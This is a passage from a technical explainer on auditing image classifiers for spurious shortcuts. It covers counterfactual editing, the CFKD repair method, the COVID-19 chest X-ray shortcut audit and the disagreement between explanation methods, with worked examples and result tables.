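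A reconstruction can match the original's features perfectly and still get details wrong. In the tag example, the features don't depend on the tag's colour, so the reconstruction with a white tag and the original with a black one have the same features. The check finds only details that contradict the features. To test whether the features depend on the tag's colour, one can repaint the tag and run the model again. If the features don't change, the colour in the reconstruction came from the decoder rather than the features. A diffusion decoder can also produce several reconstructions from different noise, and details that vary between them probably came from the decoder too.

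### Editing the features before decoding

Changing the features and decoding them again can show how a model encodes some property. Allakhverdov and colleagues did this with colour. They took 1,024 photographs, swapped red and blue in each, and looked for a matrix Q that turns the original patch tokens f into the tokens of the swapped photographs:

f′ = Qf, with QᵀQ = I and QQ = I

The first condition means that Q preserves lengths and angles. The second means that applying Q twice restores the original, just as swapping two colours twice does. In two dimensions, for example, the matrix that flips the sign of the second coordinate, turning (3, 2) into (3, −2), meets both.

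They then applied Q to the features of new photographs. For SigLIP2, the decoded images looked nearly identical to reconstructions of photographs whose colours really had been swapped. Since the decoder had learned nothing about the swap, this is good evidence that SigLIP2 stores colour in a simple and consistent form. The result doesn't show that a classifier built on these features uses colour.

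Neukirch and colleagues edit features to see what a learned concept looks like. They reduce the concept's part of the features to 25%, decode the original and edited features from the same noise, and mark the pixels that change. They repeat this with five noise samples and take the median to remove accidental differences. In photographs of indigo buntings, three concepts from ConvNeXt appeared to correspond to the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches.

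Editing may produce features that no real image would. Neukirch and colleagues mixed the features of two photographs, decoded the mixture into a picture, and encoded that picture again. The new features usually matched the mixture worst when the two photographs were mixed equally. A decoder will still return a picture for features that no real image produces, but the picture can be misleading. Neukirch and colleagues therefore suggest developing a way to detect features outside the range the method can handle.

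### The error of a separate autoencoder

All the decoders above start from the features of the model under study. An autoencoder that someone trains separately on the same images has its own encoder E and decoder D, and its reconstruction error is

‖x − D(E(x))‖²

A high error means the image is unlike those the autoencoder has learned to reproduce. If very few chest X-rays in the training data show a pacemaker, a scan with a pacemaker will probably have a high error. The error is a useful warning that the diagnosis may be unreliable, but it doesn't explain the diagnosis. The classifier plays no part in the calculation, so the error is the same whether or not the classifier relies on the pacemaker.

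A spurious signal can have a very low reconstruction error because it is common in the training data. An autoencoder trained on thousands of hospital tags will reproduce a tag almost perfectly. In the brightness example, it will also reproduce the lesions from both scanners, since the training data includes many of each.

A model's internal vectors can be good for reconstructing images but poor for classifying them. SD-VAE's reconstructions are more exact than those from DINOv2, but Zheng and colleagues report that a linear classifier on SD-VAE's vectors gets only about 8% of ImageNet photographs right, against 84.5% for DINOv2.

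### Counterfactual images

An autoencoder or other generator becomes more useful for explaining a classifier once the classifier's score guides changes to its code. Let z be the generator's code for an image, G(z) the decoded image and s the classifier's score. A basic method repeats the step

z ← z + η∇_z s(G(z))

where η is the step size. The gradient shows which small change to the code raises the score fastest. After each step, the generator decodes the new code and the classifier scores the resulting image. Subtracting the gradient lowers the score instead. Gifsplanation, which Sun and colleagues tested on chest X-rays, works in this way.

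In the brightness example, the classifier's score is 10 × (lesion brightness − 0.6). Suppose the code has two entries, which give a brightness of 0.5 + 0.1z₁ and a lesion diameter of 12 + 3z₂ millimetres. At z = (0, 0), the brightness is 0.5 and the score is −1, so the classifier labels the lesion benign. The gradient of the score is (1, 0), because z₁ affects the brightness and z₂ does not. Moving two units along it raises the brightness to 0.7 and the score to +1, and leaves the diameter at 12 millimetres. The new picture shows the same lesion, only brighter, and the classifier now labels it cancer. This classifier's heatmaps outlined the lesion in both scans but did not show that the diagnosis depended on brightness.

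Changing the pixels directly is often less informative, because the search can find changes that fool the classifier but that nobody can see. A generator helps keep the search among realistic images. It doesn't fully prevent misleading changes, and Bender and colleagues list several newer methods that use diffusion models to reduce the problem.

Unlike feature inversion, a counterfactual image gives direct evidence that an edit changes the classifier's output, because the classifier scores the edited image itself. However, this evidence applies only to the edit. If adding a tag to an untagged scan changes the classifier's output to "cancer", the classifier responds to tags, but something else must have caused its original output.

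#### StylEx

An edited image is hard to interpret when many things in it have changed at once. StylEx, which Lang and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to separate the changes. According to Allakhverdov and colleagues, it adjusts the internal code of an image generator to find minimal, independent changes that affect a classifier's decision, such as a different background or object shape. A person can then judge separately whether the effect of each change makes sense.

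In 2024, Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to medical images, including retina photographs and chest X-rays, and asked a panel of experts to interpret the changes it found. Some changes matched known signs of disease, while others looked like confounders. StylEx can show that a change affects the classifier's score, but experts had to judge whether the change was medically meaningful.

### Repairing a model with counterexamples

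Bender and colleagues use counterfactual images to repair a classifier as well as explain it. Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), needs a "teacher" who can judge whether an edit changed the property that matters.

Suppose a classifier should recognise smiles but relies on a bold watermark. The generator edits a photograph of a serious face until the classifier labels it "smiling". If the edit only made the watermark bolder, the teacher rejects the new label, and the image enters the training data as "serious", a counterexample to the classifier's shortcut. If the face now smiles, the image enters as "smiling". The classifier then trains on the extended data, and the process repeats.

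Bender and colleagues decide when to stop by tracking the share of counterfactual images that the teacher accepts. A high share means the classifier's answer now mostly changes when the right property changes. Ordinary validation data wouldn't work here because it usually contains the same spurious signal.

They tested CFKD on the four tasks that Delzer and Bender also used (squares, smiles, blond hair, and breast cancer cells in lymph node tissue), and on microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries. Growing follicles have more cell layers than early-stage ones, but they tend to be larger too. Of the 1,507 follicle images, 82% fit the rule that large means growing, so a classifier could do fairly well using size alone.

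The table shows accuracy averaged equally over four groups, which are the two classes with and without the spurious signal. A classifier that relied entirely on the signal would score 50%. In the first four tasks, each method had 1,000 images and the signal was strongly linked to the class.

| Method | Squares | Smiling | Blond hair | Breast cancer | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
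| Random edits by a diffusion model | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Giving rare groups more weight (DFR) | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Removing the signal's direction (P-ClArC) | 78.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| Penalising sensitivity to that direction (RR-ClArC) | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| CFKD | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on every task except breast cancer. Random edits by the same diffusion model helped much less, so the gain comes from choosing edits that expose the classifier's mistakes and labelling them correctly. The counterfactual images also changed as expected. To change the classifier's answer, the generator altered a follicle's size before the repair and the inner cells afterwards.

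The gain was smaller for UNI, a pathology foundation model. The accuracy of a linear classifier on UNI's vectors rose from 70.6% to 75.2% on the breast cancer task, compared with 73.6% when rare groups were given more weight.

Both CFKD and the methods it was compared with had privileged help. The other methods received perfect labels for the spurious signal, which Bender and colleagues say put CFKD at a disadvantage. But in most experiments CFKD's teacher was another classifier, trained on data without the artificial link between signal and class. A hospital with such a classifier would have little need to repair the faulty one. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but Bender and colleagues tested this only on the squares, with a weaker link and one round of feedback. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance, so careless labelling can do harm.

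The choice of generator matters just as much. CFKD uses a recent method called SCE. With three older methods, ACE, DiME and FastDiME, accuracy on the breast cancer task was 55.3%, 48.4% and 50.8%, no better than with the original classifier and sometimes worse. A generator can also work for one kind of signal and fail on another. ACE worked almost as well as SCE for smiles (79.4%) but had no effect on the squares.

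### Edits that change too much

A counterfactual image may change several properties when the classifier uses only one. Suppose larger lesions were also brighter in the generator's training images, so the generator learned a single entry z that controls both. The brightness is 0.5 + 0.1z and the diameter is 12 + 3z millimetres. Moving z from 0 to 2 changes the diagnosis as before, but the lesion also grows from 12 to 18 millimetres. A radiologist might reasonably conclude that the classifier relies on size. Enlarging the lesion without brightening it would show otherwise, because the score would stay at −1.

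Bias in the generator's training data can also undermine the repair. In the celebrity photographs, most blond people are women. A generator that has learned this pattern may produce a blond woman when it is used to turn a dark-haired man blond. The teacher accepts the new label because the hair has changed. The training data then gains another blond woman and no blond man, so the classifier can keep using gender to predict hair color. Bender and colleagues describe this swapping of common groups as a failure of some other methods, and they chose SCE partly to avoid it.

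A generator can sometimes produce combinations that are missing from the data. For example, CFKD still worked on the squares and smiles tasks when every training image followed the spurious pattern. In both tasks, though, the spurious signal and the relevant property are in different parts of the image, so a generator can easily change the watermark without changing the mouth. The extra brightness from a scanner, however, is on the lesion. If every malignant lesion in the generator's training data is bright, the generator may be unable to make a lesion look malignant without making it brighter.

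## Combining the signals in one audit

An auditor who suspects the scanner could darken a lesion by hand and run the classifier again, even if no generator can separate brightness from malignancy. Knowing to test brightness is harder, but the methods that take less compute can help by narrowing down what to edit.

### An order for the methods

For the brightness classifier, an audit could start with the latent space. The auditor plots the internal vectors of 500 benign scans, sees two groups, and learns from the hospital's records that they come from different scanners. Heatmaps for both groups outline the lesion, so a tag in the corner is an unlikely explanation, but any property of the lesion could still be responsible. Reconstructions show lesions of similar shape in both groups but brighter ones in the second, so the auditor now suspects brightness in particular.

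To test this, the auditor first darkens a lesion from the second group by 0.2, which lowers the score from +1 to −1. Darkening the same number of pixels elsewhere leaves the score unchanged. The auditor then predicts that the classifier will call most benign lesions from the brighter scanner malignant, and collects new scans from that machine to check.

The new scans matter because searching through many images and settings will usually turn up some odd-looking group by chance. The order of the steps can also change. If the first heatmap highlights a hospital tag, the auditor can remove the tag straight away. Some audits begin with a drop in accuracy at another hospital.

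The table estimates what each method would probably reveal about the faults described earlier, plus one that every image shares.

| Fault | Heatmaps | Latent space | Reconstructions | Edits | Data from another source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tag | Show it | Shows it | May show it | Show it | Show a drop |
| Blur or tint over the whole image | Usually miss it | Shows it | May show it | Show it | Show a drop |
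| Scanner that brightens lesions | Usually miss it | Shows it | May show it | Show it | Show a drop |
| Tag missing from the inspected images | Miss it | May show it | Miss it | Show it if someone adds the tag | Show a drop |
| Wrong training labels | Usually miss them | May show them | Miss them | Usually miss them | Show a drop if the new labels are right |
| Near-duplicates in the test set | Miss them | Shows them | Miss them | Miss them | Show a drop |
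| Scanner signature in every image | Miss it | Misses it | May show it | May show it | Show a drop |

The latent-space entries assume that the signal doesn't match the diagnosis perfectly, and the edit entries assume that someone tries the right edit. The last column looks best, but a drop doesn't identify the fault, and there may be no drop if the new source has the same fault.

### The COVID-19 X-ray audit

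DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) combined most of these steps in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Many research groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 very accurately on chest X-rays, but they usually published instructions rather than the trained models, as DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The auditors therefore trained their own convolutional networks in the same way and eventually audited hundreds of versions.

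#### The data and the drop

They built their first dataset in the usual way. The negative X-rays came from a collection of 112,120 images from one hospital in the United States, and the positive ones from 408 images that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of lettering, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

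The first step of the audit fails when a signal matches the diagnosis perfectly, because the two can't be told apart in the latent space. Training a network to ignore the source, a common repair, also fails in this case because the network would have to ignore the disease as well.

The second dataset looked safer because its positive and negative images came from the same regional hospital system, but the two collections covered different periods. The negative images came from a collection of 96,270 X-rays from one hospital in Valencia, while the positive images came from 1,596 X-rays from several hospitals.

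DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. They measured the AUC, the chance that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The networks did very well on new images from their own dataset, but those trained on the first dataset lost half of their advantage over guessing when tested on the second. Networks trained on the Valencia data also did much worse on the other dataset, so taking both classes from one region had not solved the problem.

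The drop could have had other causes. The positive images from papers probably showed clear signs of disease, whereas many positive patients in Valencia had only a positive laboratory test, and their lungs may have looked normal. The researchers therefore counted the Valencia images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained, as it did with two simpler models. These checks make shortcuts the most likely explanation, but they don't identify the shortcuts.

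#### What the heatmaps showed

The heatmaps came from expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that compares the image with many reference images instead of a single black one. The importance of pixel i is

φ_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i]

where f is the model's output, x′ is a random reference image, α is a random number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over both. DeGrave and colleagues used COVID-negative training images as references.

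In the brightness example, each of the lesion's 100 pixels has a gradient of 0.1. If the reference images have brightness 0.5 there, a lesion with brightness 0.7 gets 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 at each pixel. The total is 2, which equals the difference between the scores of +1 and −1. A lesion with brightness 0.5 gets zero everywhere. Unlike plain gradients, this method would give the two scans different maps, though neither map would show that the scans differed in brightness.

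On the X-rays, the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They often highlighted laterality markers (the letters that show which side of the body is which) and arrows that appeared only in the images from papers and websites. For one positive image, the map was brightest in the bottom corners. For another, it highlighted only the diaphragm.

The markers were an obvious candidate for a shortcut because their style differed between the collections. The highlights on the diaphragm and the image edges were harder to interpret. They could reflect how the patient was positioned, but a heatmap can't distinguish position from contrast or any other property of the same region. Even a highlighted marker doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues note that expected gradients provably does not credit unimportant pixels, but in the experiments of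 Adebayo and colleagues, integrated gradients highlighted tags even for models that hardly used them.

#### What the generated images added

The next method turned negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse. It used CycleGAN, which trains two image generators, G and F, together with two networks that try to tell generated images from real ones. If x is a negative image and y a positive one, training also tries to keep

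‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

small. An image that goes to the other class and back should return almost unchanged, which discourages the generators from replacing it with a different patient.

The generators changed the brightness of the lungs in ways consistent with real signs of COVID-19. They also added and removed markers and annotations, and altered the image borders. The heatmaps had highlighted some of these regions, but the generated images showed what differed there.

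Unlike the counterfactual images in the previous section, these came from generators that were trained without the classifiers. They show how the two collections differ, possibly in ways that the classifiers ignore. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran the classifiers on the transformed images, and the classifiers reliably predicted the new class. They conclude that the generators had altered most of the features the classifiers used. The result does show that the changes together were enough to reverse the prediction, but not how much each contributed, because the lungs and the markers changed in the same image.

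#### Editing one thing at a time

To separate these effects, the researchers manually swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image and measured the change in the log odds of COVID-19, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

Giving each image the other marker raised the negative image's log odds by 13.85 and lowered the positive image's by 5.63. An increase of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million, which would raise a predicted probability of 1 in 100,000, for example, to about 91%.

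The p-values were 0.005 for the negative image and 0.001 for the positive one. The researchers calculated them as (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of random swaps and r is how many of those swaps had a larger effect than the marker. With 1,000 swaps, that means four random patches had a larger effect than the marker in the negative image and none did in the positive one. This is strong evidence that the marker mattered in these two images, but it doesn't show how much of the network's accuracy depended on markers. Removing the markers from every test image and measuring the AUC again would test that more directly.

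The shoulder example best shows how the methods can work together. Heatmaps highlighted the shoulders and collarbones in positive images but not in negative ones. The shoulders also tended to be at the very top of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones, so the researchers guessed that the network was responding to shoulders in the upper corners. When they moved the shoulder region of a negative image to the top, the log odds rose by 6.57, a larger increase than all but four of 1,000 random patches produced. The heatmap then highlighted the shoulders too. The researchers would have had no reason to try this edit if they had seen only the heatmap of the original negative image.

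#### What the audit could not settle

A network could still rely on shortcuts at the outside hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can predict a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed through the body front to back or back to front, about as well on outside images as on familiar ones. If men test positive more often in both places, a COVID-19 network could use signs of sex in both, which would raise its score on the outside test. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in both datasets.

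The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They reason that half of it disappeared at the outside hospitals, and some of the rest may also have come from shortcuts. This is plausible, but the audit didn't measure how much of the performance came from real signs. It showed that sex and viewing direction could serve as shortcuts, but not that the COVID-19 networks used them. Some of the lost half could also have come from real signs that were harder to recognise in images processed differently.

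The heatmaps and generated images both show differences within the available data, so they could not settle this. A better test would compare positive and negative patients from the same hospitals, matched for sex, positioning and viewing direction. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each hospital in a study should contribute both kinds of patient.

An auditor can also test the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", classifiers that respond to a single image property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID-positive images from the negative ones, that property is a possible shortcut. The tests showed differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain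 other shortcuts, such as markers or positioning. A model trained on COVIDx also might not use either difference.

### Merging two signals in one map

Some researchers combine the signals in a single method, so that nobody has to compare several pictures. *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) is an early example. A variational autoencoder turns an image into a short list of latent values, each with a mean and a spread, and rebuilds the image from them. Training keeps the values for normal images close to a standard bell curve, so an image with unusual values is probably abnormal.

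Liu and colleagues then apply the Grad-CAM formula, with a latent value in place of a class score, to find which parts of the image produced those values. They call the results attention maps, although the maps contain no attention weights. To get one map of everything unusual in an image, they add up the means of all the latent values and use the gradient of the sum.

They tested this on videos of a footpath, where the abnormal objects included cars and bicycles. The usual method, which marks the pixels where the image and its reconstruction differ, had an AUC of 0.86 for separating abnormal pixels from normal ones. The new maps scored 0.89 to 0.92, depending on the layer. This is reasonable evidence that latent values can help locate unusual objects. One weakness of adding up the means is that the formula may discard features that pushed a value unusually low, because their gradients are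 negative. The maps also explain only the autoencoder, so they don't show whether a separate classifier relies on the car.

*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) combines a class-specific map with a sparse autoencoder trained on the transformer's vectors. The method starts with Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention. For each patch, it multiplies the strength of every sparse feature by the gradient of the class score with respect to that feature, then combines the results into one number. It uses this number to strengthen or weaken the attention to the patch before combining the layers.

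Suppose a patch of an X-ray has a rib feature with a strength of 3 and a gradient of 0.1, and a lettering feature with a strength of 2 and a gradient of 0.5. Multiplying each strength by its gradient gives 0.3 and 1.0, so the patch gets a total of 1.3. Another patch may have stronger features but a lower total if the class score hardly depends on them.

Šula tested the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and everyday photographs, using a Base vision transformer and a version of CLIP. The gains over gradient-weighted attention alone, across all three datasets, were:

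| Faithfulness measure | Relative improvement |
|---|---|
| SaCo | 10.5–34.8% |
| Faithfulness correlation | 9.7–43.0% |
| Pixel flipping | 1.8–10.8% |

All three gains were statistically significant on one dataset, and two of the three were on each of the others. No measure got worse on any dataset. These are relative gains, so a correlation that rose from 0.10 to 0.14 would count as a 40% improvement and still be weak. Šula also reports that neither the feature strengths nor the gradients improved the maps on their own, so the method needs both.

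This is good evidence that two signals can make a more faithful map than one. But the final map again has one number per patch, so it no longer shows that the lettering contributed 1.0 and the rib only 0.3. An auditor looking for shortcuts may find those separate contributions more useful than the improved map. The faithfulness measures also don't test whether the map helps anyone find more faults.

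### When one method depends on another

When methods run in sequence, mistakes in one also carry over to the next. Delzer and Bender measured this in their April 2026 reproducibility study, which compared five ways of repairing a faulty classifier. Four of them require labels showing which images carry the spurious signal. Two of the four use explanations: P-ClArC removes the signal's direction from the vectors, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to it. The other two are DFR, which retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. The researchers ran all four with the true labels and again with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps. The fifth method, CFKD, uses counterfactual images and needs no such labels.

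The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and signal. Where there are two numbers, the first uses true labels and the second uses SpRAy's labels. In the "one rare group" rows, the signal was evenly spread in one class and strongly linked to the other.

| Task | Original | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
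| Squares, one rare group | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Breast cancer, one rare group | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

SpRAy's labels led to lower accuracy in 14 of the 20 comparisons. On the follicles, repairing the classifier using RR-ClArC with these labels made it worse. The table also leaves out the hardest cases, the four of nine task versions where SpRAy's labels were too poor to use.

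Some of the differences are noise. On the first squares task, SpRAy got only about three of 1,000 labels wrong, yet RR-ClArC scored 7.2 percentage points higher with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones.

A major reason is that there were too few rare cases to choose the settings reliably. In all the tasks except the follicles, the validation data contained only two images from each rare group. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 points. A classifier that guesses at random gets both images right a quarter of the time, so with dozens of settings to compare, some bad ones will look excellent. In the smiling task, one of RR-ClArC's 20 best-looking settings would have worked almost as well with SpRAy's labels as the best setting with true labels. The researchers chose a worse one because of the mislabelled validation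 images.

CFKD had the best average in six of the nine versions when the other methods had true labels. Delzer and Bender helped develop CFKD, so this isn't independent confirmation. Its lead also depends on how well the competing methods are run. On the follicles, CFKD was 10.6 points ahead of DFR in their 2025 paper with colleagues, but only 1.2 points ahead here. On the breast cancer task with one rare group, CFKD didn't improve the average, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

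The methods also differ in training time. Retraining with P-ClArC usually took a minute or two once the researchers had the signal's direction. RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200 passes through the training data, and Group DRO sometimes more than 1,000, although on these small datasets that still took less than two hours.

CFKD needed the most computation because it trains an image generator and then makes four edited versions of each image, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. A second classifier again judged the edits. A doctor who spent ten seconds on each of those 4,000 edits would need about 11 hours. CFKD therefore replaces labelling the signal with judging edits, which may be easier when nobody knows what the signal is.

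### Does combining methods help?

Combining methods is much more useful if they fail for different reasons. If three methods each miss 30% of faults independently, all three will miss only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of them. But if all three are heatmaps and the fault is that the model relies on the lesion's brightness, they will probably all miss it. Agreement between Grad-CAM, AttnLRP and a deletion test would show only that the lesion matters. Adding a frequency view or an edited image would help more than a fourth heatmap.

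More methods also mean more false alarms. If each of five methods wrongly flags a sound model 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one will flag it 41% of the time. Following up every warning takes extra testing time, but an auditor who ignores isolated warnings may miss a fault that only one method could detect.

Explanation methods often disagree even when none of them is faulty. Suppose two heatmaps each mark their top ten of 196 patches and share four. By chance they would share only about half a patch on average, but six of each map's ten patches are still missing from the other. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists and found that 84% encountered such disagreements in their daily work. They also compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and the methods often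 disagreed. They found no principled approach that practitioners used to choose between conflicting explanations.

Someone without such a rule may choose the explanation that looks most sensible, which favours plausibility over faithfulness. Averaging the maps doesn't solve this. If one map correctly marks a scanner's tag and four others mark the lesion, the average will mostly show the lesion.

A disagreement can be useful if the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while a deletion test measures the effect of removing a region, so their results for the same patch can differ and both be correct. When a heatmap marks the lungs and an edited image changes only the lettering, the obvious next step is to edit the lungs and the lettering separately, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

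*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that different explanation methods agree more. This could make the explanations easier to use. But while agreement between two methods gives both some support on an ordinary model, it is weaker evidence here because the training rewarded it. Both methods could still miss the same fault. The paper recommends using explanations alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model, which is still necessary after this training.

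People may also trust a set of explanations more than they should. In the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, one kind of explanation usually did not make people reject a faulty model. Three reassuring pictures might be even more persuasive than one. However, Šula cites clinical research in which multimodal explanations made physicians better at detecting model failures and biases. Giulivi and colleagues found that heatmaps helped people guess a model's correct predictions, while reconstructions helped them guess its mistakes. Showing both might combine these advantages, but it might also leave people unsure which picture to trust.

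Controlled comparisons give only limited support for combining signals. In Šula's experiments, a merged map beats the gradient-weighted attention it builds on, but only on faithfulness. Liu and colleagues compare their maps with reconstruction error, a competing method rather than one of the two parts they merged. DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps, generated images and manual edits on the same networks, but didn't test how many of the shortcuts an auditor would have found with one method alone.

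A direct test would give auditors a mix of sound and faulty models and randomly assign each auditor either the best single method or the full set. Both groups would need the same time, since the group with more methods might otherwise do better just by looking longer. The score would have to count sound models wrongly rejected as well as faults found. The test would also need faults such as the brighter lesion, because using only visible tags would make a heatmap look sufficient.
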